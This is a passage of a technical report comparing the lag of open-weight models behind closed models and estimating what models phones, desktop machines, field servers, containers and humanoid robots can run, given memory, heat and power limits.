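The first estimate is the only one restricted to small machines. Epoch AI compared the best closed models with models that fit on a card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500, using four measures. For example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, *Open-weight models*, shows no newer version of this estimate.

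Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models of any size between January and May 2026, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimates for public and private benchmarks come from about 110 measurements across 17 tests. Each measurement is the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model passing it too. Developers can't train on a private benchmark's questions, even by accident, because the questions are secret.

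Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on two kinds of cybersecurity test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In the second kind of test, models attacked simulated company networks without help. The main attack required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

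The October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well as a closed model from June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

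### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the length of the test tasks, because small gaps in reliability matter more over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 72% chance of completing 32 steps without an error, while one that manages 98% has a 52% chance. This may be why AISI found a longer lag on its simulated networks than on narrow tasks, although it used fewer networks than tasks and treats the network result as weaker evidence.

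Private benchmarks probably show a longer lag because open-model developers train more closely to the public ones. Poor server setup may also make the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and if those companies set up a model badly, its scores fall. Testing every open model on a well-configured private server would help separate the two causes.

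Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also depend on when they are made. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An estimate of the lag made just after a major release will therefore be shorter than an average over several months. Labs may also have had stronger unreleased models, which no public comparison can include.

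The choice of benchmark can even reverse the trend. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date, although the average over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On the day itself, Raschka found a lag of 93 days using a different index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single set of benchmarks should not be used to track the gap over the years, because each benchmark is useful only for a particular period. For instance, once both kinds of model answer nearly everything correctly, a test can no longer show which is better.

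Three to seven months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag for the best open-weight models in late 2026, with the higher figures applying to cyber tasks and to long or unfamiliar ones. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks suggests that the lag in everyday work could be even longer.

### Smaller machines gain ability while the best models outgrow them

A given level of ability needs less hardware every year. Osman cites a study of 51 open models which found that the number of parameters needed for a fixed score halved about every 3.5 months. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B did better on some coding tests than the company's 397-billion-parameter model from a few months earlier, though the larger model still scored higher in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

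Prices show a similar trend. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. After using open-weight models to reduce the effect of competition and allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms accounted for a factor of about three.

But the best open-weight models have also grown. Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025, and K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. At 4 bits, K2.5 fits in the DGX Station's total memory, whereas K3 doesn't come close. A portable machine's owner therefore has to wait until a smaller model reaches the same level. If the halving continues, the wait is:

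months = 3.5 × log₂(parameters of the large model ÷ parameters that fit)

The table applies this to K3, with weights at 4.25 bits and a tenth of the memory set aside for other uses.

| Memory | Parameters that fit | Wait for K3's ability |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Station, all memory (748 GB) | 1.27 trillion | 4 months |
| DGX Station, HBM only (252 GB) | 430 billion | 9 to 10 months |
| Jetson Thor (128 GB) | 220 billion | 13 months |
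| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 54 billion | 20 months |

These figures are rough and may overstate the wait. The same formula gives 13 months for R1's ability to reach an RTX 5090, but EXAONE 4.0 beat R1 on GPQA Diamond after six months, though it was still two points behind on MMLU-Pro. K3 is also a mixture of experts, and an ordinary model needs fewer parameters to match it. Osman predicts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after he spoke.

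If a machine's memory stays the same, the formula gives a wait about five months longer for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters than for one with 1 trillion. The models that fit a particular machine can therefore fall further behind even if the lag of open-weight models as a group stays constant.

Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits it would need just under 600 GB and fit in a DGX Station. By Raschka's measure, it was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind, but if it is as large as K3, it needs twice the station's memory. The lag for a DGX Station owner is therefore closer to six months than three, before counting any loss from quantization.

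### When a constant lag matters

How much ability a lag in months represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, which implies about 7 hours for an open model. If the doubling rate and the lag both held for another year, the figures would be about 54 and 31 hours, and the gap would have grown from 5 hours to 23.

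Frontier models are also improving faster. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by about 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, or about 5 points every four months. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is about 27 points per year, or 9 points every four months.

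None of this matters once a model is good enough for a task of fixed difficulty. A machine that sorts invoices or transcribes interviews doesn't get worse at the job when a better model appears elsewhere. Interconnects expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive automation, and closed models to keep their lead among people who constantly bring new problems.

The lag matters most where the machine's owner has an opponent. A company that defends its network with a model on a portable server may face an attacker who uses a stronger one in a data centre. AISI points out that the lag can also help defenders, because those with access to the best closed models have a few months to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them.

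A lagging model can still be dangerous if it can do the task. Epoch AI provided GLM-5.3 with security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to create working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

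## Portable machines, from phones to shipping containers

Portable machines range from phones that draw a few watts to containers that need as much electricity as a factory. In 2025, Reddi's *Generative AI at the Edge* described models with more than 100 billion parameters as exclusive to large cloud data centres. A desktop computer that fits in one hand can now run some models of that size, and sixteen of these computers linked together can run Kimi K3.

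The table shows typical machines in late 2026. The last column gives the largest model that can generate text for one user at a comfortable reading speed, usually with about 4 bits per parameter. Machine weights and prices not given as exact figures are estimates.

| Machine | Memory | Maximum power | Weight | Cooling | Price | Largest useful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 to 16 GB | 10 to 12 W | 0.2 kg | Surface of the case | About $1,000 | 4 to 8 billion parameters |
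| High-end laptop | Up to 128 GB | About 100 W | 2 kg | Fans | From about $5,000 | About 120 billion |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 240 W | 1.2 kg | Fans | $6,995 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | Up to 512 GB | A few hundred watts | About 4 kg | Fans | $12,299 with 256 GB | GLM-5.2 (744 billion) |
| DGX Station | 748 GB | 1,600 W | 40 kg | Closed liquid loop | $93,000 to $132,000 | About 1 trillion |
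| Eight-GPU server in a transit case | 768 GB | About 7 kW | About 100 kg | Fans | About $150,000 | About 1 trillion |
| Container | 2 TB and up | 14 kW to 1 MW | Several tonnes | Air conditioning or liquid | Hundreds of thousands of dollars and up | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |

### Why phones slow down

A phone's memory has to hold the operating system and other apps as well as the model. With 4-bit weights, a model with 8 billion parameters takes just over 4 GB, about as much as most phones can spare.

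Heat is a tighter limit for long jobs, because a phone has no fan and can lose heat only through its surface:

heat lost in watts = surface area × heat transfer per square metre and degree × temperature difference

A large phone has a surface of about 0.027 square metres. In still air, each square metre loses about 10 W of heat for every degree the case is warmer than the room. If the whole case is at 42 °C, about as hot as a phone can get before it is unpleasant to hold, it loses 5.4 W in a room at 22 °C. The phone can draw twice that for a minute or two while its case warms up, but then it has to slow down. On a 35 °C day, it can sustain less than 2 W.

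In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had two phones write the same long essay 20 times in a row with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its speed within three essays and settled at about 24 tokens per second. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over the whole test and settled near 10. The phones ran different software, so the results are weak evidence of which has the better chip.

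A phone can often get more done by running slowly from the start. In one *EnerInfer* (2026) test, a phone at full speed produced 690 tokens in 40 seconds before its case reached the temperature limit. At a slower, more energy-efficient setting, it ran for 165 seconds and produced 1,784 tokens. Chips need a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so power rises faster than speed.

For the same reason, rest breaks don't help. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a phone training a small model settled at about half its initial speed. When it alternated ten minutes of training with two minutes of rest, it completed 11 to 12% fewer steps per hour than when it trained without a break. The phone ran faster after each rest, but only for a few minutes.

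Heat can also slow prefill, when a model reads its input, more than decode, when it writes its answer. *ThermE* (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a small edge computer at 48 °C for two and a half hours. After 45 minutes, the first token of each answer took 2.43 times as long to appear as before the chip slowed down, but later tokens took only 11% longer. Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode, so the computer had probably slowed its processors much more than its memory. A machine in a desert might therefore write almost as fast as usual but take more than twice as long to read a document.

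Laptops have fans, so battery power usually limits them before heat does. Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested a laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 4050 GPU, which produced 132 tokens per second on battery power. The GPU drew 34 W, less than half its 75 W rating, because the battery couldn't supply more. Twenty essays took about five and a half minutes and used 12% of the charge, so a full battery would last about 45 minutes.

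### Small desktop machines

NVIDIA's DGX Spark is 15 cm square and 5 cm high. It has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as a Jetson Thor, 128 GB at 273 GB/s, and draws up to 240 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. It cost $3,999 at launch. Funk (2026) reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* that NVIDIA raised the price from $4,699 to $6,995 in October 2026 because memory had become expensive. A version with half the memory now costs $4,999, more than the full version did in September.

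The Spark's speed depends mainly on how many weights a model uses per token. StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review* includes tests of a Spark with Mistral Small, which uses all of its 24 billion weights for every token. At 8 bits per weight, the bandwidth formula gives a maximum of 11 tokens per second, and the Spark produced 9. It produced 55 tokens per second with Qwen3 Coder, a mixture of experts that has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token.

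Owners can link several Sparks to run larger models. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* reports 26 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Flash on one machine and 82 for a later version of the model on two. Three Sparks can hold GLM-5.2 if its 744 billion weights are compressed to 272 GB, or about 2.9 bits each. Speed also depends heavily on software. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports only 6.28 tokens per second for a less compressed version of GLM-5.2 on four Sparks, using a program that sends data between the machines over ordinary network connections.

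The most ambitious of these clusters runs the full Kimi K3 on sixteen Sparks. According to another forum post, *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, the cluster writes 21 tokens per second at the start of a conversation and 11 after 120,000 tokens. Reading those 120,000 tokens takes almost three minutes. Together, the machines cost about $112,000, weigh about 19 kg and draw up to 3.8 kW, not counting the network equipment. Their price is lower than many sellers charge for a DGX Station, which has too little memory for K3. However, ServeTheHome got just over one token per second per user from the smaller Kimi K2.5 on eight such machines, so a buyer can't count on this speed without a lot of software work.

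Apple's Mac Studio has more and faster memory in one box, with up to 512 GB at 1.2 TB/s in the M5 Ultra version (Apple, 2026). Generating each token with GLM-5.2 at 4 bits requires reading about 20 GB from memory, so the limit for one user is about 60 tokens per second. The DGX Station's limit for the same model is lower because the station has to keep about half of the weights in memory that is a third as fast as the Mac's. The Mac is much slower at arithmetic, though, so it takes longer to process a long document before it starts writing.

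Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each could also hold K3. Apple says four together run models up to three times as fast as one. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling tested four linked machines of the previous generation, which together had enough memory for the largest open-weight models of 2025.

### The DGX Station's two pools of memory

The DGX Station is the largest machine that can stand beside a desk and plug into a wall socket. On 230-volt mains, it draws about 7 amperes, which an ordinary socket can supply. StorageReview notes that MSI's version is limited to 1,300 W on supplies of 100 to 114 volts, such as Japan's.

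DGX Station prices vary widely. *DGX Station profile* (Turland, 2026) lists quotes collected in July 2026 that ranged from about $96,700 to $116,500. TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100* lists Supermicro's version at $92,887, while Newegg charges $125,990 for it. The newest version, from HP, starts at $132,000 (Leong, 2026, *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000*).

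NVIDIA says the machine can run models with up to a trillion parameters. A model of that size takes 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, so only about half of it fits in the 252 GB of HBM, and the rest must go in the slower LPDDR. The table gives the limits for a model with 32 billion active parameters, which requires reading 16 GB of weights per token.

| Where the weights are | Read from HBM | Read from LPDDR | Time per token | Tokens per second |
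|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in HBM (if they fitted) | 16 GB | None | 2.3 ms | 444 |
| Half in each pool | 8 GB | 8 GB | 21 ms | 47 |
| In proportion to the size of each pool | 5.4 GB | 10.6 GB | 28 ms | 36 |

Putting half of the weights in HBM would leave only 2 GB there for conversations, so a practical arrangement falls between the last two rows, at about 40 tokens per second. LPDDR accounts for about 95% of the reading time in both cases, so a GPU with twice the HBM bandwidth would hardly make the model faster.

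The best-known measurement agrees with this prediction but provides little support for it. An NVIDIA representative told Turland that Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, produces 40 to 50 tokens per second on a DGX Station. That is the total for all users, and Turland couldn't find out how many there were, how long their conversations were or what software the machine ran. A single user would mean the machine came close to its theoretical limit, which is rare, while five users would have got at most ten tokens per second each.

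### Better measurements of the DGX Station

StorageReview published more detailed results for MSI's version of the machine. It measured the GPU reading LPDDR at 390 GB/s, close to the advertised 396. NVIDIA also advertises a 900 GB/s link between the GPU and the CPU, but the link can't deliver data faster than the memory can supply it. StorageReview then tested models of increasing size, with inputs and outputs of 512 tokens.

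| Model | Size of weights | Kept in LPDDR | Tokens per second, one user | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 125 GB | None | 193 | 4,801 (128 users) |
| MiniMax M3 | 233 GB | 21 GB | 197 | 1,041 (32 users) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 307 GB | 114 GB | 43 | 168 (32 users) |
| GLM-5.2 | 433 GB | 216 GB | 36 | 139 (32 users) |

When a large part of the model is stored in LPDDR, a single user gets about a fifth of the speed, and the combined speed across many users falls even more. With GLM-5.2, the machine also ran out of HBM for storing conversations at 32 users.

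The last three results are best cases because the reviewers had the software guess several tokens ahead and set it to accept a fixed number of guesses every time. In normal use, some guesses are wrong. MSI also hosted the machine, which the reviewers controlled remotely, but they chose all the software.

The bandwidth formula can be checked against the GLM-5.2 result. For each token, the model uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or one in 32. StorageReview kept the weights used for every token in HBM and moved only experts to LPDDR, so the GPU read about 216 ÷ 32 = 6.75 GB per token from LPDDR. That takes 17 milliseconds, and reading the rest from HBM takes about two more, which limits the speed to roughly 50 tokens per second. (The limit of just under 40 in the previous section assumed that the weights used for every token were also split between the two pools.) Guessing ahead probably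 saved little, because each guessed token uses its own experts.

The machine therefore reached about 70% of the limit. If a trillion-parameter model also reached 70% of its limit, one user would get just under 30 tokens per second instead of 40. StorageReview didn't test a model that large, so this is an estimate.

Turland's other figures are consistent with these results. NVIDIA's representative gave about 35 tokens per second for one user of Nemotron-3-Ultra, somewhat below StorageReview's best case. At a conference in mid-2026, a DGX Station ran GLM-5.2 at 60 tokens per second, but only after someone had removed about a third of the model's experts. An earlier attempt with a 4-bit version reached about 25.

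At just under 30 tokens per second, a person can chat comfortably with the model, but a coding agent would need about half an hour to write 50,000 tokens. The same generation of GPU does far more work in a data centre. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* reports 5,601 tokens per second per GPU in a GB300 rack when each user gets 50 tokens per second. One GPU in the rack serves about 112 people at the speed the DGX Station might offer one or two, mainly because the rack can keep the whole model in HBM.

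Early buyers have mostly used the DGX Station for research and development, and for smaller models. Researchers at the software company Snowflake trained a 32-billion-parameter model on texts of 136,000 tokens, using the LPDDR to store data that the GPU needed less often. A Cornell group found that each pass through its training data took about 20% less time than on its shared cluster. The machine can split its GPU into up to seven parts, so several people can use it at once. StorageReview concludes that the machine is best for writing and testing software for data-centre GPUs, and that there is little reason to buy one for anything else.

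NVIDIA allows owners to link two DGX Stations. Together they have 1,496 GB of memory, still about 60 GB too little for K3's weights.

### Transit cases and containers

People who work away from offices often carry servers in transit cases, which are tough plastic boxes that hold a rack on rubber or spring mounts. HP's DGX Station could travel this way because it can be mounted in a rack, taking up five standard units of height (about 22 cm). The owner would still have to keep the surrounding air between 15 and 32 °C in the field.

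pi3g's *NVIDIA DGX Station GB300 compared with 4x / 8x RTX PRO 6000* describes an alternative, a rack server with four or eight workstation GPUs, each with 96 GB of memory. The eight-GPU version has 768 GB, slightly more than a DGX Station, and all of it is fast, with a combined bandwidth of 12.8 TB/s. The limit for the trillion-parameter model would be 800 tokens per second, compared with about 40 on the DGX Station. Actual speeds would be much lower because the GPUs exchange data over ordinary server connections, but the server should still be faster than the DGX Station. It costs about $150,000 and draws about 7 kW, more than four times the DGX Station's power. pi3g sells these machines, so its comparison isn't independent.

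Dust is a problem for any machine that cools itself with outside air. To remove 1.6 kW with air that warms by 15 °C, a DGX Station's fans have to move about 7,700 cubic metres of air a day. If each cubic metre contains a milligram of dust, as it might near a mine or a dirt road, the fans draw in about 8 grams a day. A 7 kW server moves four times as much air. A filter stops most of the dust but gradually clogs, and the chips slow down as the airflow drops. Crews need spare filters and time to change them, or a sealed enclosure with its own air conditioner.

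Vibration can loosen connectors and crack solder joints. During StorageReview's tests, a DGX Station with loose power connectors lowered its power limit and kept running. That is useful far from a repair shop, though the crew might not know why the machine had slowed down. The crew can replace the Station's LPDDR modules individually, but the GPU and its HBM are part of the main board. A group of Sparks is easier to repair because the owner can carry a spare for $6,995. If one of sixteen Sparks fails and there is no spare, the remaining fifteen have too little working memory for K3's weights and long conversations.

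A container data centre puts the racks, power equipment and cooling inside a standard shipping container, usually 20 or 40 feet long. Trucks, ships and trains can carry it without special equipment, and it needs only firm ground, electricity and a network cable or satellite link. The American company Armada announced a megawatt-scale version in 2025. A container that uses this much power is still portable, but its owner can move it only every few months.

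The smallest useful container for K3 would hold one server with eight B300 GPUs, like the one Runpod used. Such a server has about 2.3 TB of HBM and draws about 14 kW. Fans cool it, so the container needs air conditioning but no liquid supply. A container could carry the weight of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, but the rack is too fragile to travel over rough roads without special protection. The owner would also have to set up dry coolers outside the container to remove 227 kW of heat.

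### Running away from the grid

Fuel and batteries limit how long each machine can run in the field. The table assumes that batteries store 200 watt-hours per kilogram and that a diesel generator produces 3.5 kWh of electricity per litre, about 35% of the energy in the fuel. It also assumes that each machine runs at maximum power all day, and leaves out external cooling.

| Machine | Power | Energy per day | Batteries for one day | Diesel for one day |
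|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 240 W | 5.8 kWh | 29 kg | 1.6 litres |
| DGX Station | 1.6 kW | 38 kWh | 190 kg | 11 litres |
| Sixteen DGX Sparks | 3.8 kW | 92 kWh | 460 kg | 26 litres |
| Server with eight RTX PRO 6000s | 7 kW | 168 kWh | 840 kg | 48 litres |
| Server with eight B300s | 14 kW | 336 kWh | 1.7 tonnes | 96 litres |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 5.4 MWh | 27 tonnes | 1,560 litres |

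The battery figures are realistic for a good electric-car battery but optimistic for ready-made portable power stations, which often store less than half as much per kilogram because they include a case and electronics. Small generators are also less efficient than large ones. At 2.5 kWh per litre, a DGX Station would use 15 litres of fuel a day.

In hot places, cooling adds to these totals. An air conditioner typically uses 1 kW to remove 3 kW of heat, so a machine in a closed tent or container needs about a third more electricity. In a mild climate, dry coolers and pumps for the rack would add less, perhaps a tenth.

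For running longer than a few hours, diesel is far lighter than batteries. Eleven litres weigh about 9 kg, a twentieth of the weight of the batteries they replace, although the generator may add 50 kg or more. Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but a square metre of panel produces only about 1 kWh on a sunny day. A DGX Spark would need 6 square metres, a DGX Station almost 40, and a rack about three-quarters of a football pitch. Each would also need batteries for the night.

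A person on foot can carry enough batteries to power a phone, a laptop or, for part of a day, a DGX Spark, which can run a model with roughly 100 billion parameters. Ten kilograms of batteries would run a Spark for about eight hours at full power, and much longer if it answered only occasional questions.

A vehicle can support everything in the table except the rack. A parked electric car with a 75 kWh battery could run a DGX Station for almost two days. A van towing a 20 kW generator could run the eight-B300 server and its air conditioner on about 130 litres of fuel a day, so a 1,000-litre tank would last just over a week.

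A rack needs a convoy, with separate trucks for the rack, the dry coolers, the fuel and a generator weighing several tonnes. About 10,000 litres of fuel would run the generator for six days. The van can already run K3, so the convoy could serve many more users but wouldn't run a more capable open-weight model. The extra capacity could matter to an army headquarters with hundreds of analysts or thousands of agents, but would rarely matter to a small team.

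A satellite terminal draws about 100 W, less than half as much as a Spark, and gives its user access to the best models in any data centre. So a portable machine makes most sense where a connection is unavailable, unreliable, jammed or forbidden.

### Installations in the field and on isolated networks

Some users keep a computer air-gapped, meaning disconnected from outside networks, even in a well-equipped building, so that nobody can steal its data over the internet. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA supports air-gapped use of the DGX Station for classified and regulated work. Open-weight models suit air-gapped machines because the owner can download the weights on another computer and bring them in on a drive.

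Developers of closed models have also installed them on isolated networks. In 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies so that analysts could use it on secret documents. The model could read the documents but did not learn from them. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory installed one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for scientists at three US nuclear weapons laboratories, and later moved the machine to a classified network. Google sells a version of Gemini that customers can run on disconnected servers in their own buildings, and Singapore's government agencies were among the first to adopt it.

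Apart from their location, these installations are data centres, because the closed models run on large servers or supercomputers. Google also makes a portable air-gapped appliance, weighing about 45 kg, for places such as disaster zones and remote research stations. At its launch in 2024, its AI services were translation, speech recognition and reading text from images, which all need much smaller models than Gemini. A developer that installs a closed model also has to trust the customer to protect the weights, which is easier to accept when the model is in a guarded laboratory than when it is on a portable server in a truck.

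Field installations have mostly used smaller or more specialised models. The US Navy fitted the destroyer USS Fitzgerald with software that predicts machinery failures from sensor readings. In 2025, Booz Allen Hamilton and Meta put a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.2 on a computer in the International Space Station, so that astronauts could search technical documents without waiting for a link to Earth. A ship's generators supply hundreds of kilowatts or more, far more than a DGX Station needs, so salt air, vibration and the lack of a technician are more likely obstacles than power.

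Other organisations use portable machines where they already have electricity but want to keep the computing close to their work. According to VentureBeat, the Electric Power Research Institute uses a DGX Station for weather forecasts that help make power grids more reliable, and Medivis is adding image-interpreting models to its software for surgeons. NVIDIA showed a DGX Spark as the onboard computer of TRINITY, a three-wheeled vehicle for one person. The Spark runs a model that interprets camera images and talks to the driver.

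Isolated machines are hard to keep up to date. Over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second, K3's 1.56 TB would take about 35 hours to download, so a courier with a solid-state drive is often faster. On an air-gapped network, staff also have to check every file before bringing it in, including security fixes for the operating system. Updates therefore tend to arrive in infrequent batches, which adds to the lag that open-weight models already have.

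## Running the model inside a robot

If a robot's onboard computer slows down, the robot can drop what it is holding or fall over, whereas a slow portable server keeps its user waiting. The robot's computer therefore has to finish each calculation before a deadline. It also shares a battery with the motors and gives off heat inside the robot's body.

### How large and small models divide the work

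A robot has to make some decisions faster than others. A walking robot has to adjust its joints hundreds of times per second to stay balanced. It needs new instructions for its arms and hands a few times per second, and a new plan, such as which dish to fetch next, at most once per second.

A single large model can't meet the fastest deadlines. To run a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights 200 times per second, a computer would have to read from memory at 2,800 GB/s, ten times Jetson Thor's bandwidth. Many robot makers therefore combine a large, slow model with a small, fast one.

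The American company Figure has published details of such a system for its humanoid robots. Figure's *Helix* describes a vision-language-action model (VLA), which uses a planning model and a movement model to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version with a third model, for balance. The sizes and speeds in the table come from these two accounts, and the last column assumes 16-bit weights.

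| Layer | Output | Times per second | Parameters | Weights read per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A summary of the scene and the goal | 7 to 9 | 7 billion | About 110 GB |
| Movement | Target positions for the joints | 200 | 80 million | 32 GB |
| Balance | Commands to the motors | 1,000 | 10 million | 20 GB |

The planning model condenses a camera image, the robot's posture and an instruction in ordinary language into a list of numbers, which it stores in memory shared by both models. The movement model combines the latest list with newer images and joint positions to calculate where each joint should go. It runs without waiting for the planning model, so it uses each list about 25 times before the next one arrives.

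The movement model therefore always works with a slightly outdated plan. Figure prepared it for this by training the two models together, with the same time gap between their inputs as on the real robot.

### Why late output makes movement jerky

Other VLAs issue several movements at once, in a short sequence called an action chunk. The robot carries out one chunk while the computer calculates the next. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) ran one such model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, with chunks of 50 movements and replaced each chunk after the robot had carried out 20 of them.

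If a robot carries out 50 movements per second, it needs a new chunk every 400 milliseconds. A computer that takes 150 milliseconds per chunk has time to spare. One that takes 450 milliseconds falls further behind with each chunk, and when the robot runs out of movements it stops until more arrive.

Delay causes errors even when the robot doesn't stop, because the model calculates each chunk from images taken before the calculation began. An object moving at 20 cm per second travels 3 cm in 150 milliseconds and 9 cm in 450. The new chunk may also start from a position other than the one the arm has reached, which makes the arm jump. Pohland and colleagues used real-time chunking to reduce this problem. This technique treats the movements the robot will make during the calculation as fixed and fits the rest of the new chunk to them.

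The average delay can hide these problems, since one late chunk is enough to interrupt a movement. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software that passes messages between a robot's programs can add irregular delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds. It also cites models that produced about 30 outputs per second when running alone but only 6 to 12 when the robot's sensors were active, because everything on the computer shares the same memory.

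Repeated copying of the camera images and competition from other programs that process them are more likely causes of that slowdown than the volume of raw video. Three 4K cameras produce about 2 GB/s of uncompressed video, which can't account for much of the slowdown because it is less than 1% of Thor's memory bandwidth.

### The energy budget

A robot's runtime depends on the combined power of its body and its computer:

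runtime = battery energy ÷ (body power + computing power)

The table applies this to a humanoid with a 2 kWh battery and a body that draws 300 W on average, assuming the robot could carry and cool each computer.

| Computer | Power | Runtime | Computer's share of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 W | 6 h 40 min | 0% |
| Jetson Thor, lowest setting | 40 W | 5 h 53 min | 12% |
| Typical onboard computer | 100 W | 5 h | 25% |
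| Jetson Thor, highest setting | 130 W | 4 h 39 min | 30% |
| One data-centre GPU | 1,300 W | 1 h 15 min | 81% |
| DGX Station | 1,600 W | 1 h 3 min | 84% |

Chiam and colleagues give figures of 1.2 to 1.4 kW for a data-centre GPU and about 2 kWh for the robot's battery, which is enough to run both the GPU and the body for 75 minutes in normal motion. These figures don't support their claim that the GPU would "flatten the battery in minutes". Even if the body constantly drew 2 kW, the top of their range for peak power, the battery would last 35 minutes. To empty it in ten minutes, the robot would have to draw 12 kW, nearly as much as a server with eight such GPUs. But the GPU would, as they say, use more power than the rest of the robot in normal motion, and losing three-quarters of the runtime would be reason enough to leave it out.

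Many humanoids use more than 400 W. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) cites the battery maker LG Energy Solution as saying that most run for two to four hours per charge, compared with an industrial shift of eight to twelve hours. A robot that runs for two to four hours on a 2 kWh battery draws an average of 500 to 1,000 W. The computer has less effect on running time when the body uses more power. If the body draws 600 W, removing a 100 W computer adds only about half an hour of running time on the same battery.

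Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes a 2.3 kWh battery that runs the company's newest robot, Figure 03, for five hours "at peak performance". The robot and its computer would therefore use 460 W on average, so the robot can't be drawing its peak power throughout. Charging at the maximum rate of 2 kW takes at least 70 minutes, so a robot that alternated between working and charging could work at most about 80% of the time.

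### Battery weight and power surges

A bigger battery lets a robot run for longer, but the robot uses more power to carry it. Suppose a humanoid weighs 60 kg, including 10 kg of batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Its body draws 300 W, or 5 W per kilogram, and its computer draws 100 W, so it runs for five hours. If the owner replaces the computer with a 1.3 kW GPU and still wants five hours, the robot needs 44 kg of batteries. About 4 kg of that supplies the energy to carry the extra batteries. The robot would weigh 94 kg, before counting the GPU's cooling equipment.

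Space is limited too. Figure's first robot carried its battery in a backpack. For Figure 03, the company increased the energy density by 94% and fitted the battery inside the torso. Flaherty reports in *structural battery boost for humanoid robot* that the battery's case is also part of the robot's frame, which saves weight.

The motors can also disrupt the computer's power supply, because many of them can draw heavy current at once when the robot lifts something or catches its balance. Hawkins points out that a battery designed only to store as much energy as possible may let its voltage drop during these surges, which can make the robot's controller cut out. Builders can electrically separate the computer from the motors. *Cutting the Cord* (Shaw, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot on wheels, costing less than $1,300, whose power system shields the computer from voltage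 changes caused by the motors.

### Getting rid of heat inside a closed body

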